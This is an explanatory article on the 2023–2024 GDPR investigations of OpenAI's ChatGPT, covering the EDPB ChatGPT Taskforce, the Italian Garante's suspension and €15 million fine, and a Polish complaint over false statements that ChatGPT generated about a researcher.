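# National GDPR investigations of OpenAI and the EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce, 2023–2024

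## Why several countries investigated OpenAI at once, and the questionnaire they shared

The American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text, much of it about real people, and writes by predicting what is likely to come next. In 2023 data protection authorities in several EU countries, including Italy, Poland, Spain, France and Germany, opened separate investigations into OpenAI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. These authorities belong to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which set up a ChatGPT Taskforce in April 2023 to coordinate the investigations. Only the Italian investigation led to a fine. The Court of Rome annulled that €15 million fine in March 2026.

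### What the GDPR asks of a company that trains a language model

The GDPR covers any information that identifies a person, either directly, like a name or photograph, or in combination with other facts that someone could reasonably obtain. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. OpenAI is the controller for ChatGPT.

In May 2023 OpenAI told the Garante, the Italian data protection authority, that its training data came from three sources: public internet pages, material licensed from other companies, and text from users and from trainers working for OpenAI. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that ended its investigation, records this answer. Most of the legal trouble comes from the internet pages, which OpenAI or a contractor gathered by web scraping. Scraping software visits a page, copies its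 contents and, unless someone restricts it, follows every link it finds. Most people on those pages have never dealt with OpenAI and do not know that it copied anything.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain what the law requires of a company in this position. They were published three years after the investigations began, but the articles they explain already applied in 2023. The company must collect data for a stated purpose and take only what that purpose needs. It must tell people what it is doing, unless informing them individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), it must keep personal data correct and fix or erase what is wrong. People can ask to see the data held on them, have errors corrected and have data deleted, and they can object to the processing. The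 company must also be able to prove that it complies. The guidelines acknowledge that it is "not obvious" how to do that with a scraped collection, since the company may not know whose data are in it.

All processing of personal data also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Few of these suit scraped pages. OpenAI had no contract with the people whose data it scraped, no practical way to ask millions of them for consent, and no legal obligation to process their data. It relied on legitimate interest, as private companies that scrape for AI training often do.

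Legitimate interest is a test with three parts, and a company has to pass all of them:

1. It, or a third party, must pursue an interest that is lawful.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. A developer that could reach the same result with less personal data, for instance by using synthetic data, has a problem here.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test, and most of the argument about ChatGPT happens inside it.

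The company can strengthen its case in the balancing test by adding safeguards, such as excluding certain kinds of website or deleting personal data early. So scraping can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the company does it. This is largely why authorities could not settle the matter from the statute alone and had to find out what OpenAI had done.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of sensitive data, which it calls special categories, unless an exception applies. Even when one does, the processing still needs a legal basis under Article 6. These categories include information on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and any large scrape of the internet will collect a great deal of it.

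### Who may enforce it, and why nobody was in charge of OpenAI

Each EU country has its own supervisory authority, a public body that enforces the GDPR on its territory, and in Germany each state has one too. An authority can demand information from a company, order it to change, limit or stop what it is doing, and fine it. Article 83 caps fines for the gravest breaches at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Within two weeks in spring 2023, the Garante used its powers short of a fine. It temporarily halted OpenAI's processing of data on people in Italy, sent a list of questions, and then named the changes it wanted before it would lift the halt.

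The GDPR applied to OpenAI, an American company, because Article 3 extends the regulation to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

OpenAI's location affected which authorities could bring a case against it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, the supervisory authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment becomes the lead authority for its cross-border processing. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision. Except in urgent cases, another authority with concerns about the company has to work through the lead authority. Many large American technology companies have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on them.

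A company needs an establishment in the EU, not just customers there, to come under the one-stop-shop, and OpenAI had none in 2023. According to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary brought the company under this arrangement on 15 February 2024. Until then, each national authority was competent on its own territory and did not have to wait for or defer to the others. In principle, OpenAI could have faced more than two dozen proceedings about one product, with authorities asking the same questions in different words and reaching contradictory conclusions. One authority could have found scraping a web page lawful while another found the same act unlawful, although both applied the same regulation.

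### The taskforce and its mandate

Italy acted first, and its suspension of ChatGPT forced other countries to take a position. Two weeks later, on 13 April 2023, EDPB members discussed the suspension and created the taskforce. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Established ChatGPT task force regarding potential enforcement actions*, they wanted to cooperate more closely and exchange information on possible enforcement against OpenAI. *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the taskforce as comprising every EU supervisory authority, which would include those without a ChatGPT case of their own.

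The EDPB did not define the taskforce's job until nine months later, at its plenary meeting of 16 January 2024. According to the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), the taskforce was to exchange information between authorities about their dealings with OpenAI and their enforcement work, help them coordinate public statements about that work, and "swiftly" identify a list of issues on which the various cases needed a common approach.

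The taskforce was a working group in which national authorities could seek agreement before deciding their cases separately. It could not decide a case or fine anyone, and an authority that disagreed with its conclusions did not have to follow them. The EDPB itself could bind national authorities, but mainly to settle disputes over a lead authority's draft decision, and in 2023 OpenAI had no lead authority.

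### The common questionnaire

The most practical result was a common questionnaire for OpenAI, which members of the taskforce drew up and annexed to their May 2024 report. It contains five pages of what the Irish law firm Philip Lee calls "very detailed questions". Authorities did not have to use it. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) describes it as a possible basis for exchanges with the company.

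Asking the same questions lets the authorities at least start from the same facts, even if they later disagree about the law. If one authority asked how OpenAI selects websites and another asked whether it has consent, nobody could compare their files.

The Decoder lists the main subjects, and each of them corresponds to a duty that an authority would have to test:

| Subject of the questions | What an authority needs to learn from the answers |
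|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which of the six grounds OpenAI claims for each use of data, and whether it carried out the three-part test for legitimate interest |
| Transparency | What OpenAI tells its users, and what it tells people who appear in scraped text but have never opened ChatGPT |
| Data security | How OpenAI protects personal data against leaks and unauthorised access |
| Retention periods | How long OpenAI keeps data, and whether it deletes them once the purpose is gone |
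| Individuals' rights | Whether a person can in practice see, correct or delete data, or object to their use, when a model has learned from them |

A letter from outside the taskforce shows how concrete such questions can get. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces Britain's own version of the GDPR, wrote to OpenAI in June 2023. The ICO (2023) asked for copies of any written assessments behind OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest. If none existed, OpenAI was to describe how it had tested purpose, necessity and balance. The letter also asked for complete lists of the open-source datasets used in training and of the third parties and sources that had supplied personal data, along with any estimate of how much personal data the datasets contained. Such requests help an authority learn whether a company did its legal analysis beforehand, because a company that didn't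 will have to say so or write the analysis on the spot.

Who sent the common questionnaire is less clear. The Decoder reports that "several authorities" submitted it to OpenAI and names none of them.

Italy wrote its own first questions to OpenAI. The Garante sent them on 4 April 2023, nine days before the taskforce existed. They covered how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about the use of their data, how it kept out children under 13, and a data breach of 20 March 2023 in which some users had seen the titles of other people's chats. News of that breach had started the Italian investigation. When the Garante sent a second request on 6 October 2023, the taskforce was six months old, but Italy, whose action had prompted the coordination, was already well into its own case. The second request dealt with age verification and with OpenAI's replies to the first.

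### The preliminary views of May 2024

The taskforce's report is dated 23 May 2024, and the EDPB published it the next day. It divides ChatGPT's processing of personal data into five stages: collecting training data, pre-processing it (which includes filtering), training, exchanging prompts and answers with users, and reusing prompts for further training. The legal position differs between stages. For example, people can read a notice before they type something into ChatGPT, but not before an old forum post of theirs ends up in a training set.

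The report did not reject OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interest for web scraping, but it left open whether the scraping was lawful. It said that adequate safeguards could tip the balancing test in the company's favour. Its examples, quoted in 5 Essex's *The Data Brief*, are precise collection criteria, the exclusion of certain categories of data or of sources such as public social media profiles, and measures to delete or anonymise personal data. William Fry points out that OpenAI bore the burden of proof.

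The report was stricter on sensitive data. Article 9 has an exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public". As Philip Lee explains, the report held that the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the information accessible to the general public, and that its being available online is not enough. A post about a neighbour's illness, for example, would not qualify. The report also acknowledged that nobody can check every item in a scraped collection individually, which makes the exception very hard to use at scale.

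Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report* notes that OpenAI also relied on legitimate interest to reuse users' prompts. Here the taskforce gave weight to whether OpenAI told users clearly enough that their conversations might train later models. According to activeMind.legal, this would play a significant role in the authorities' pending assessment of the legal basis.

Under the GDPR, fairness means that processing must not be unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the people concerned. The taskforce concluded that OpenAI therefore could not transfer its own risks to users. Even if the terms and conditions make users responsible for what they type, the company remains responsible for the personal data in those prompts. Because people will type in personal data about themselves and others whatever the terms say, OpenAI has to plan for it.

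The taskforce's report gave OpenAI some leeway on transparency, accepting that with scraping on this scale it is "usually not practicable or possible to inform each data subject" (quoted in Verdict, 2024). It asked for more transparency about ChatGPT's answers. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* cites a requirement to tell users explicitly that the text, however well formed, "may be biased or made up".

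The report called OpenAI's transparency measures, such as these warnings, useful against misreadings of ChatGPT's output but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Reuters. The reasoning is hard to fault, because a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may stop a careful reader from believing that a named man has a criminal record, but it doesn't remove the false statement about him. It is much harder to say what OpenAI should do instead, because a language model generates each answer afresh and has no entry for the man that an engineer could correct.

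The same difficulty affects the report's remarks on individuals' rights. People must have an easily accessible way to exercise these rights, but OpenAI suggested that they ask for erasure where correction was not technically feasible. Global Relay takes this to mean that users cannot get a wrong statement about themselves corrected and can only stop ChatGPT from repeating it. The GDPR grants correction and erasure as separate rights and lets the person choose between them, though having only erasure may be tolerable for someone whose birth date ChatGPT gets wrong.

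The report presented its views as preliminary and as a "common denominator" among the national authorities, and left each free to reach its own conclusion. It did not find that OpenAI had broken the law. Commentators read it in opposite ways. Verdict wrote that OpenAI's scraping was "still not compliant" with EU rules, which overstates what the report says. Philip Lee called the report "perhaps more accepting than many were expecting", which is closer to the text.

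After more than a year, the taskforce had not said whether the scraping behind ChatGPT was legal. Global Relay noted that the taskforce's conclusions were only preliminary, and that various national authorities had reportedly been waiting for it to finish its work and make recommendations. According to the taskforce's report, the national investigations were still open, so their results could not yet be described in full. That is a fair procedural reason, because an authority that declares a practice unlawful in a joint paper before hearing from the company invites a challenge to its later decision. But if the reports about waiting authorities were right, the taskforce and the authorities were each waiting for the other to finish, and the taskforce was badly placed to end the deadlock because it had no power to decide.

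The privacy lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm made the opposite criticism. They read the passage on sensitive data as a ban on training with such data from public websites. In an article that their firm summarises (MoFo, 2024), they argued that such a ban would make functional language models impossible and was untenable under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice.

The EDPB later widened the taskforce's remit from ChatGPT to joint responses on urgent GDPR questions about AI in general, according to BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*. The board returned to the open question of scraping in draft guidelines, which it adopted for public consultation in July 2026. They still give no general yes or no. Companies can still rely on legitimate interest if they pass all three parts of the test, and the list of safeguards is longer than in 2024.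 It includes, for example, avoiding websites that clearly oppose scraping. The EDPB also moved some way towards its critics on sensitive data. It now considers that a Court of Justice ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, can be relevant where a company picks up such data only incidentally and takes technical and organisational measures against collecting and spreading them. Whether that reasoning covers a particular model again depends on the case.

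## Italy: from the suspension of ChatGPT to the €15 million fine

### The leak and the emergency order

The Italian case began with a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see other people's data for nine hours on 20 March 2023. The bug exposed chat titles, names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of the credit cards subscribers used to pay for ChatGPT Plus. The Garante later established that it affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours. Of the people whose data may have leaked, 440 were in Italy. OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source library and fixed it the same day.

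This was a minor data breach, but the press reports led the Garante to look at ChatGPT as a whole. On 30 March its president issued emergency order no. 112, which the authority's board ratified on 8 April. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the four concerns behind the order: OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data; it had no proper legal basis for using the data in training; ChatGPT gave out false information about people; and nothing kept out children under 13, although OpenAI's own terms set 13 as the minimum age. These were still allegations at this stage, since the Garante did not send OpenAI its first questions until five days after the order.

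The Garante's order no. 112 required OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT and to reply within 20 days. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, although the Garante had not explicitly ordered it to take ChatGPT offline.

### Nine conditions for reopening

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April offering a meeting. Its managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later, and in letters of 6 and 7 April the company asked the Garante to lift the restriction. In response, the Garante's order no. 114, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), set nine conditions. The Garante would suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven, but would continue its investigation.

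| What the Garante required | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public notice explaining the use of data in training, addressed to non-users as well | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and a help page covering training |
| 2. A tool for non-users to object to training on their data | 30 April | Put up an online form for people in Europe |
| 3. A tool for correcting false output about a person, or erasing the data if correction was technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
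| 4. A link to the notice that people could read before registering | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Consent or legitimate interest, instead of contract, as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. A tool for users to object, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. An age gate to exclude minors by their stated age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and had those aged 13 to 17 confirm a parent's consent |
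| 8. A plan for age verification | Plan by 31 May, in operation by 30 September | Hired an outside company, Yoti |
| 9. An information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran an interview, newspaper notices and a web page, and proposed a video |

The Garante conceded in the third condition, a year before the taskforce published its report, that correcting a language model's output might be impossible. It accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis in the fifth condition, but reserved the right to examine OpenAI's choice later.

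ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023). The Garante acknowledged the company's "steps forward" but said it would continue its inquiry, including within the taskforce (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*, 2023).

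The April age gate relied on users to answer honestly, so a child of 11 could get past it by entering a false birth year. Condition 8 called for a stronger check. OpenAI sent the Garante five possible methods in May, and the Garante replied that the company had to choose one itself. In September OpenAI chose Yoti, an age-verification firm. After a short trial, users in Italy could prove their age with a selfie, from which software estimated it, a scan of an identity document, or a temporary card authorisation of 30 pence. Yoti sent OpenAI only a session number and the result, not the photograph or the document.

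### From questions to charges

OpenAI answered the Garante's two requests for information on 19 May and 20 November 2023, and the second reply gave more detail about training. OpenAI wrote that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a freely available collection of web pages, and the rest came from licensed datasets or from OpenAI itself. The company filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because a model needs it to learn how language works and to answer users' questions.

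The Garante brought formal charges on 26 January 2024. Apart from the dispute over the information campaign, they concerned OpenAI's conduct up to 30 March 2023. OpenAI's improvements after the suspension could therefore reduce a fine but not make the earlier conduct lawful. The Garante gave the company 30 days to respond and promised to take account of the taskforce's work, according to its press release *ChatGPT* (2024).

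OpenAI filed its defence on 11 March and appeared at a hearing on 11 April 2024. It told the Garante that at the start of 2023 it had fewer than 400 employees and had to answer many data protection authorities within a very short time. It also said that it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between the launch and March 2023, and concluded from this that users had suffered no harm. This is weak evidence about non-users, since people who did not know that OpenAI had their data had no reason to complain.

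The Garante adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and published it on 20 December. In the accompanying press release, the Garante (2024) presented the outcome as following an EDPB opinion on AI models. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates that opinion to 17 December, more than six weeks after the decision, so the findings cannot be based on it.

### The leak: OpenAI told Ireland but not Italy

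Under Article 33 GDPR, a company must report a personal data breach to the competent authority, where possible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish DPC on 23 March 2023, within the deadline. It included the number of people possibly affected in each EU country and said it had assumed in good faith that the DPC would pass this on to the Garante. OpenAI later told the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard its appeal, that it had created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, the day after the report.

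The Garante rejected the defence because OpenAI had no EU establishment. It therefore had no lead authority and had to report the leak to the authority of every country where people were affected. By OpenAI's own account, the Irish company did not exist when the leak happened. The Garante found an infringement of Article 33 but rated its seriousness as low because the leak affected few people, involved ordinary kinds of data and was fixed quickly, and because OpenAI had told at least one authority.

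### No proof of a legal basis before launch

A controller must choose its legal basis before it starts processing, and under Article 5(2) it must be able to prove that it did. When the Garante looked for proof, OpenAI provided a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, first drafted on 24 February 2023. Its legitimate-interest assessment, which should contain the three-part test, was undated. After the hearing, OpenAI stated that it had also completed the first draft of this assessment on 24 February, twelve weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

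OpenAI mainly argued that the duty had not existed earlier. It said the GDPR did not apply to it before 30 November 2022 because it offered nothing to people in the EU. According to OpenAI, it then released ChatGPT as a free research preview, without expecting a mass product, and the GDPR became applicable only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service. Work on the assessment started on 11 January 2023. On 14 March, before the suspension, OpenAI added legitimate interests to its privacy policy as a basis for developing its services.

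The Garante agreed that the GDPR applied from 30 November but rejected the argument about discovery. Article 3 asks whether a company offers a service to people in the EU, which depends on what the company does. OpenAI had put a free and easy-to-use chatbot on the open internet, where people in the EU could reach it from the first day. The Garante's reading is better because, under OpenAI's, a company could launch a product and become subject to the law only at some unspecified later point, depending on how popular the product became.

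The Garante therefore found that OpenAI could not show that it had identified a legal basis before it began, in breach of Articles 5(2) and 6. This is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports the Garante as saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", but the Garante wrote "without first identifying an appropriate legal basis" in the English version of its press release. The word "first" matters because the Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training on scraped data. It considered that a continuing matter and sent the file to the DPC.

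### A privacy policy that left out non-users

The Garante examined the privacy policy of 14 March 2023, the version in force when it suspended ChatGPT. The policy was available only in English, even for minors, and the link to it was placed where people could not read the policy before entering their details to open an account. It covered only the data that OpenAI collected from its users, not the data about people that OpenAI had taken from the internet.

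OpenAI also told users little about training. It wrote that it used their data to "improve" its services and to "conduct research". It argued that this covered training, and that since the launch a pop-up had warned users that its trainers might review conversations to improve its systems. The Garante replied that nearly every online service claims to use data for improvement, and that a reader would not guess from this that a company was training a generative model on their chats. It also said that a pop-up could supplement a privacy policy but not replace it.

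To show that it had informed non-users, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other documents published since 2016, some of which described training on public internet data. The Garante asked why an ordinary person would look for them. It also noted that this argument was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's defence that it was a specialised research organisation that did not expect a wide audience, since such an organisation could hardly assume that the public was reading its technical papers.

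The Garante found breaches of Articles 12 and 13, which set out what a company must tell people, and of the general transparency principle in Article 5(1)(a). In its appeal, OpenAI also invoked Article 14(5), the exemption for disproportionate effort. But a company relying on that exemption must still make the information publicly available, and in March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy contained nothing for non-users.

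### No age check

OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. Before the suspension, the company did not check whether users met either requirement. It replied that ChatGPT was not aimed at minors, that it filtered harmful output for all users, and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires an age verification mechanism. It also said it had met conditions 7 and 8 voluntarily.

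OpenAI relied on its contract with users as the legal basis for providing the service, as opposed to training on their data. The Garante reasoned that a controller relying on a contract must be able to show that the contract is valid. OpenAI's terms required a parent's agreement for a contract with a 15-year-old, but without any check OpenAI could not know whether a user was 15 or whether a parent had agreed. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had failed to take suitable measures under Articles 24 and 25(1). It did not accept the lack of a common European standard for age checks as an excuse.

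The Garante dropped its charge against OpenAI under Article 8, which covers children's consent to online services. That article applies only where a company relies on consent, and OpenAI relied on contract.

### The information campaign

On 15 May 2023, the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had carried out the campaign. The newspaper *La Repubblica* had published an interview with Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, in its business supplement. OpenAI had also bought space in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, put up a web page and started making an educational video, which it hoped to release through the Garante's channels.

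The Garante objected strongly three days later, because OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI then offered to run messages on national radio and television. In June the Garante said these plans fell below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

At the hearing, OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding. It said that it had no marketing department and little more than a month, and that it thought order no. 114 already set out the main content. This does not explain why it skipped the consultation, since the order plainly required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante. The campaign also had not reached radio or television by the deadline. OpenAI had a better case against the Garante's criticism that the campaign was too short, because order no. 114 set no minimum duration. The Garante found that OpenAI had disobeyed an order, which is an infringement in its own right under Article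 83(5)(e).

### What became of the accuracy charge

False statements about people were among the reasons for the suspension, and in January 2024 the Garante charged OpenAI with breaching the accuracy principle. OpenAI answered that it had warned users about errors since the launch, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models invented facts less often than those of its main competitors. When someone reported a false statement, OpenAI tried to correct the model through further training. If that failed, it blocked the person's information from ChatGPT's answers.

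The Garante did not decide whether OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. It repeated the taskforce's view that warnings do not release a company from that principle, and considered the legal question far from resolved. Because ChatGPT was still producing errors on 15 February 2024, when the DPC became the lead authority, the Garante classed the alleged breach as continuing, declared that it lacked competence over it, and sent the file to Ireland. It kept the other charges, reasoning that those infringements had ended before that date.

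Some accounts list violations that are not in the decision. Chiara, for example, opens with a list that includes the accuracy principle and Article 8, although the same article later describes the transfer of the accuracy charge to Ireland.

### How the Garante arrived at €15 million

The Garante treated the infringements on legal basis, transparency and age checks as linked processing, so a single ceiling applied to all three under Article 83(3). It counted the unreported leak and the disobeyed order each separately. OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, or €948.5 million. The ceiling for the gravest infringements was 4% of that, roughly €37.9 million, because this was more than the fixed alternative of €20 million.

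The Garante rated the linked group of infringements as highly serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data might include information about anyone in the country who was mentioned on the public web. The infringements had lasted only four months, but OpenAI got no credit for this because the Garante's own emergency order had ended them. The Garante found the infringements negligent rather than intentional, but called the negligence serious because a company cannot wait to see whether a product succeeds before complying with the law. It also held that OpenAI had gained a competitive advantage, but did not quantify it.

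In mitigation the Garante counted the new privacy notices and their placement, the age gates, and the steps OpenAI had taken to limit personal data in training. In its press release it also credited the company's cooperative attitude. It then divided the fine as follows:

- €9 million for the legal basis, transparency and age-check infringements together
- €5.68 million for failing to run the campaign as ordered
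- €320,000 for not reporting the leak to Italy

The total is 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The decision does not show how these amounts were calculated from the various factors, so it is hard to tell how much each factor weighed. The fine for mishandling a publicity campaign was almost 18 times the fine for the unreported leak, and more than half the fine for the three infringements at the centre of the case.

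The Garante also ordered a new campaign, this time for six months, on radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and had to start the campaign within 45 days of the plan's approval. The campaign was to explain how ChatGPT works, how OpenAI collects the data of users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data corrected or erased. This was the first time the Garante had used this power under Article 166(7) of Italy's Privacy Code.

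In a statement carried by ABC News, OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and "nearly 20 times the revenue we made in Italy during the relevant period". That would put its Italian revenue slightly above €750,000. OpenAI did not define the period in the statement. At the hearing, it had given the Garante its Italian revenue for January to March 2023, but the authority blacked out the figure in the published decision. A small sum is plausible because paid subscriptions had begun only on 1 February.

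However, the GDPR bases the maximum fine on worldwide turnover, not local revenue, and €15 million is less than six days of OpenAI's 2023 revenue. A fine based on Italian sales would also have taken little account of the people who used ChatGPT for free, who were most of its users, or of those who never used it. Still, OpenAI's complaint has some merit because the case had no lead authority. The Garante was policing only Italy, and every other national authority could in principle have used the same worldwide turnover to calculate its own fine. If the authorities of all 27 EU countries had each imposed €15 million, the total would have been €405 million, over 40% of that turnover.

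OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine, €7.5 million, within 60 days. It appealed instead. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision because it held that the Garante was not competent. The court did not examine whether the fine was too high.

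## The investigations in Poland, Spain, France and Germany

When the Garante fined OpenAI, authorities in four other countries had not yet decided their cases. The Polish case is the best documented, because Łukasz Olejnik, the researcher who started it, put his complaint and a later letter to the authority online. Its central question is what a company must do when its chatbot writes something false about a person, which the Garante left undecided and passed to Ireland.

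### Olejnik's complaint

Olejnik works independently on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for his own biography. It described him as an expert on web browsing histories and online tracking, and credited him with a 2020 paper called "What Web Browser History Tells Us About User Activity and Privacy", but both the title and the year were wrong. In another answer, ChatGPT named him as the author of several articles he had not written.

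On 27 March 2023, three days before the Italian emergency order, Olejnik emailed OpenAI and asked it to correct the passage about the paper. He also asked for all the information OpenAI had on him, whether from his user account or elsewhere, and for an explanation of the logic behind any automated processing.

OpenAI's first reply treated the matter as settled because ChatGPT would no longer answer questions containing Olejnik's name. In a second email, on 18 April, the company wrote that it was "unable to change the information" he had flagged, but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name if he wanted, although the first reply had presented the block as already in place. Olejnik had not asked for a block, and calls it "an obvious misunderstanding" in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*. The correspondence went on until 7 June.

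In August he complained to UODO, the Polish data protection authority, through the Warsaw lawyer Maciej Gawronski. Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data*, whose English version bears the date 29 August, alleged these infringements:

| GDPR article | What it requires | What Olejnik alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) | Lawful, fair and transparent processing | OpenAI ignored the GDPR when it trained its models on his data, and gave him evasive and contradictory answers |
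| 12 and 15 | A clear and complete answer to people who ask what data a company holds on them | OpenAI left out its training data, named no recipients and barely described its sources |
| 12 and 16 | Correction of inaccurate data without undue delay | OpenAI refused to correct the passage and blocked his name instead |
| 25(1) | Data protection built into a product from the design stage | OpenAI released a product in which it could not correct personal data |

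In the body of the complaint Gawronski also argued that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle, although his closing list omits it.

Olejnik's access claim is strong. OpenAI had sent him a document listing the data he could obtain copies of: account name, billing details, IP address, chat history, uploads, messages to customer support and forum posts. All of this came from his own use of OpenAI's services. The list did not include training data, although OpenAI admitted that its training data included personal data. The company told him only that its data came from public sources "such as the Internet" and from third parties it had vetted.

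Olejnik had also asked who received his data. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a company must name the actual recipients unless it cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. OpenAI gave him categories such as "vendors and service providers" and later a list of subcontractors. Gawronski added that ChatGPT's users are recipients too, since anyone who asks about Olejnik may receive data about him, but he accepted that OpenAI could not name them individually.

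Other evidence in the complaint is weaker. When Olejnik asked ChatGPT how it knew that he was a man, it described analysing photographs and biographical sources. Gawronski cited this as information about how OpenAI processes data, but a language model generates descriptions of its own workings in the same way as it generates biographies, and they may be just as false. He also emphasised an email of 6 May in which OpenAI wrote that it "does process" personal data through automated decisions with legal or similar effects. OpenAI argued the opposite in the rest of the email and later corrected the sentence, so it had probably left out a "not" by mistake.

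Olejnik wanted UODO to open proceedings, make OpenAI answer both requests properly, and obtain the company's data protection impact assessment with its version history, but he did not ask for a fine. The version history would show when OpenAI had considered the risks.

Gawronski also had to explain why the case belonged in Warsaw, since OpenAI's privacy policy already mentioned a business unit in Ireland. He relied on a January 2019 French decision against Google. The French authority had kept that case because Google's Irish company had no power to decide why and how Google processed data across borders. He argued that OpenAI in San Francisco likewise made the decisions about ChatGPT, so the one-stop-shop did not apply.

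### Correction or blocking

An engineer can overwrite a wrong address in a customer database, but a language model has no separate record of a person to overwrite. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and whatever the model has learned about Olejnik is spread across parameters that it also uses for other subjects.

After ChatGPT writes that a privacy researcher studies browsing histories, a title containing "web browser history" is a likely continuation, whether or not the paper exists. The false title may not appear anywhere in the training data, in which case OpenAI has no source to correct. Gawronski wrote that, unlike a search engine, which presents its source data, ChatGPT can introduce its own errors when it generates text.

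OpenAI can still train the model further on the correct information. This may fix the answer to one question, but it can disturb other answers, and a differently worded question may bring the error back. OpenAI later told the Garante that further training was its first step, before blocking, but it mentioned no such attempt in its email to Olejnik of 18 April 2023.

Blocking is technically much simpler, because software only has to recognise a name. But it suppresses true statements along with false ones and can affect other people with the same name.

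Gawronski proposed a third method, a filter that would check ChatGPT's output against a database of corrections and replace what was wrong. The filter would work outside the model, so OpenAI would not need to change the model's parameters. He argued that OpenAI could build one, since it was already able to block certain content. This argument is only partly convincing. ChatGPT can word a false claim in countless ways, which makes it much harder to recognise than a name, and the filter would miss every error that nobody had reported. However, Gawronski did not demand a perfect filter. The accuracy principle requires "every reasonable step", and he took this to mean that a company must act on reported errors, as Olejnik's was, but need not search for unknown ones.

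Correcting data and blocking it are legally different. Gawronski classified the block as a restriction of processing under Article 18, which Olejnik had not requested. Gawronski said it was not erasure either, because OpenAI still had the data.

OpenAI's best defence is the wording of the accuracy principle, which requires a company to ensure that inaccurate data "are erased or rectified". The Garante had also told OpenAI, a week before the email of 18 April, that it could erase data where correction was technically impossible. But filtering a model's output does not remove the data from the model, so OpenAI would still have to show that filtering counts as erasure.

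Whether blocking a person's name is a good substitute also depends on the person. Silicon UK's *Poland Probes OpenAI Over Data Protection Worries* describes the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT falsely wrote that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had reported the bribes to the authorities. Blocking Hood's name would remove most of the harm, but a researcher who wants people to find his work loses visibility when a widely used chatbot cannot write his name.

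Gawronski also argued that if correction really was impossible, OpenAI should have consulted the supervisory authorities. Article 36 requires a company to do so before it starts processing personal data if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. OpenAI could hardly have done this before the launch, because it had no impact assessment yet.

### UODO's unfinished case

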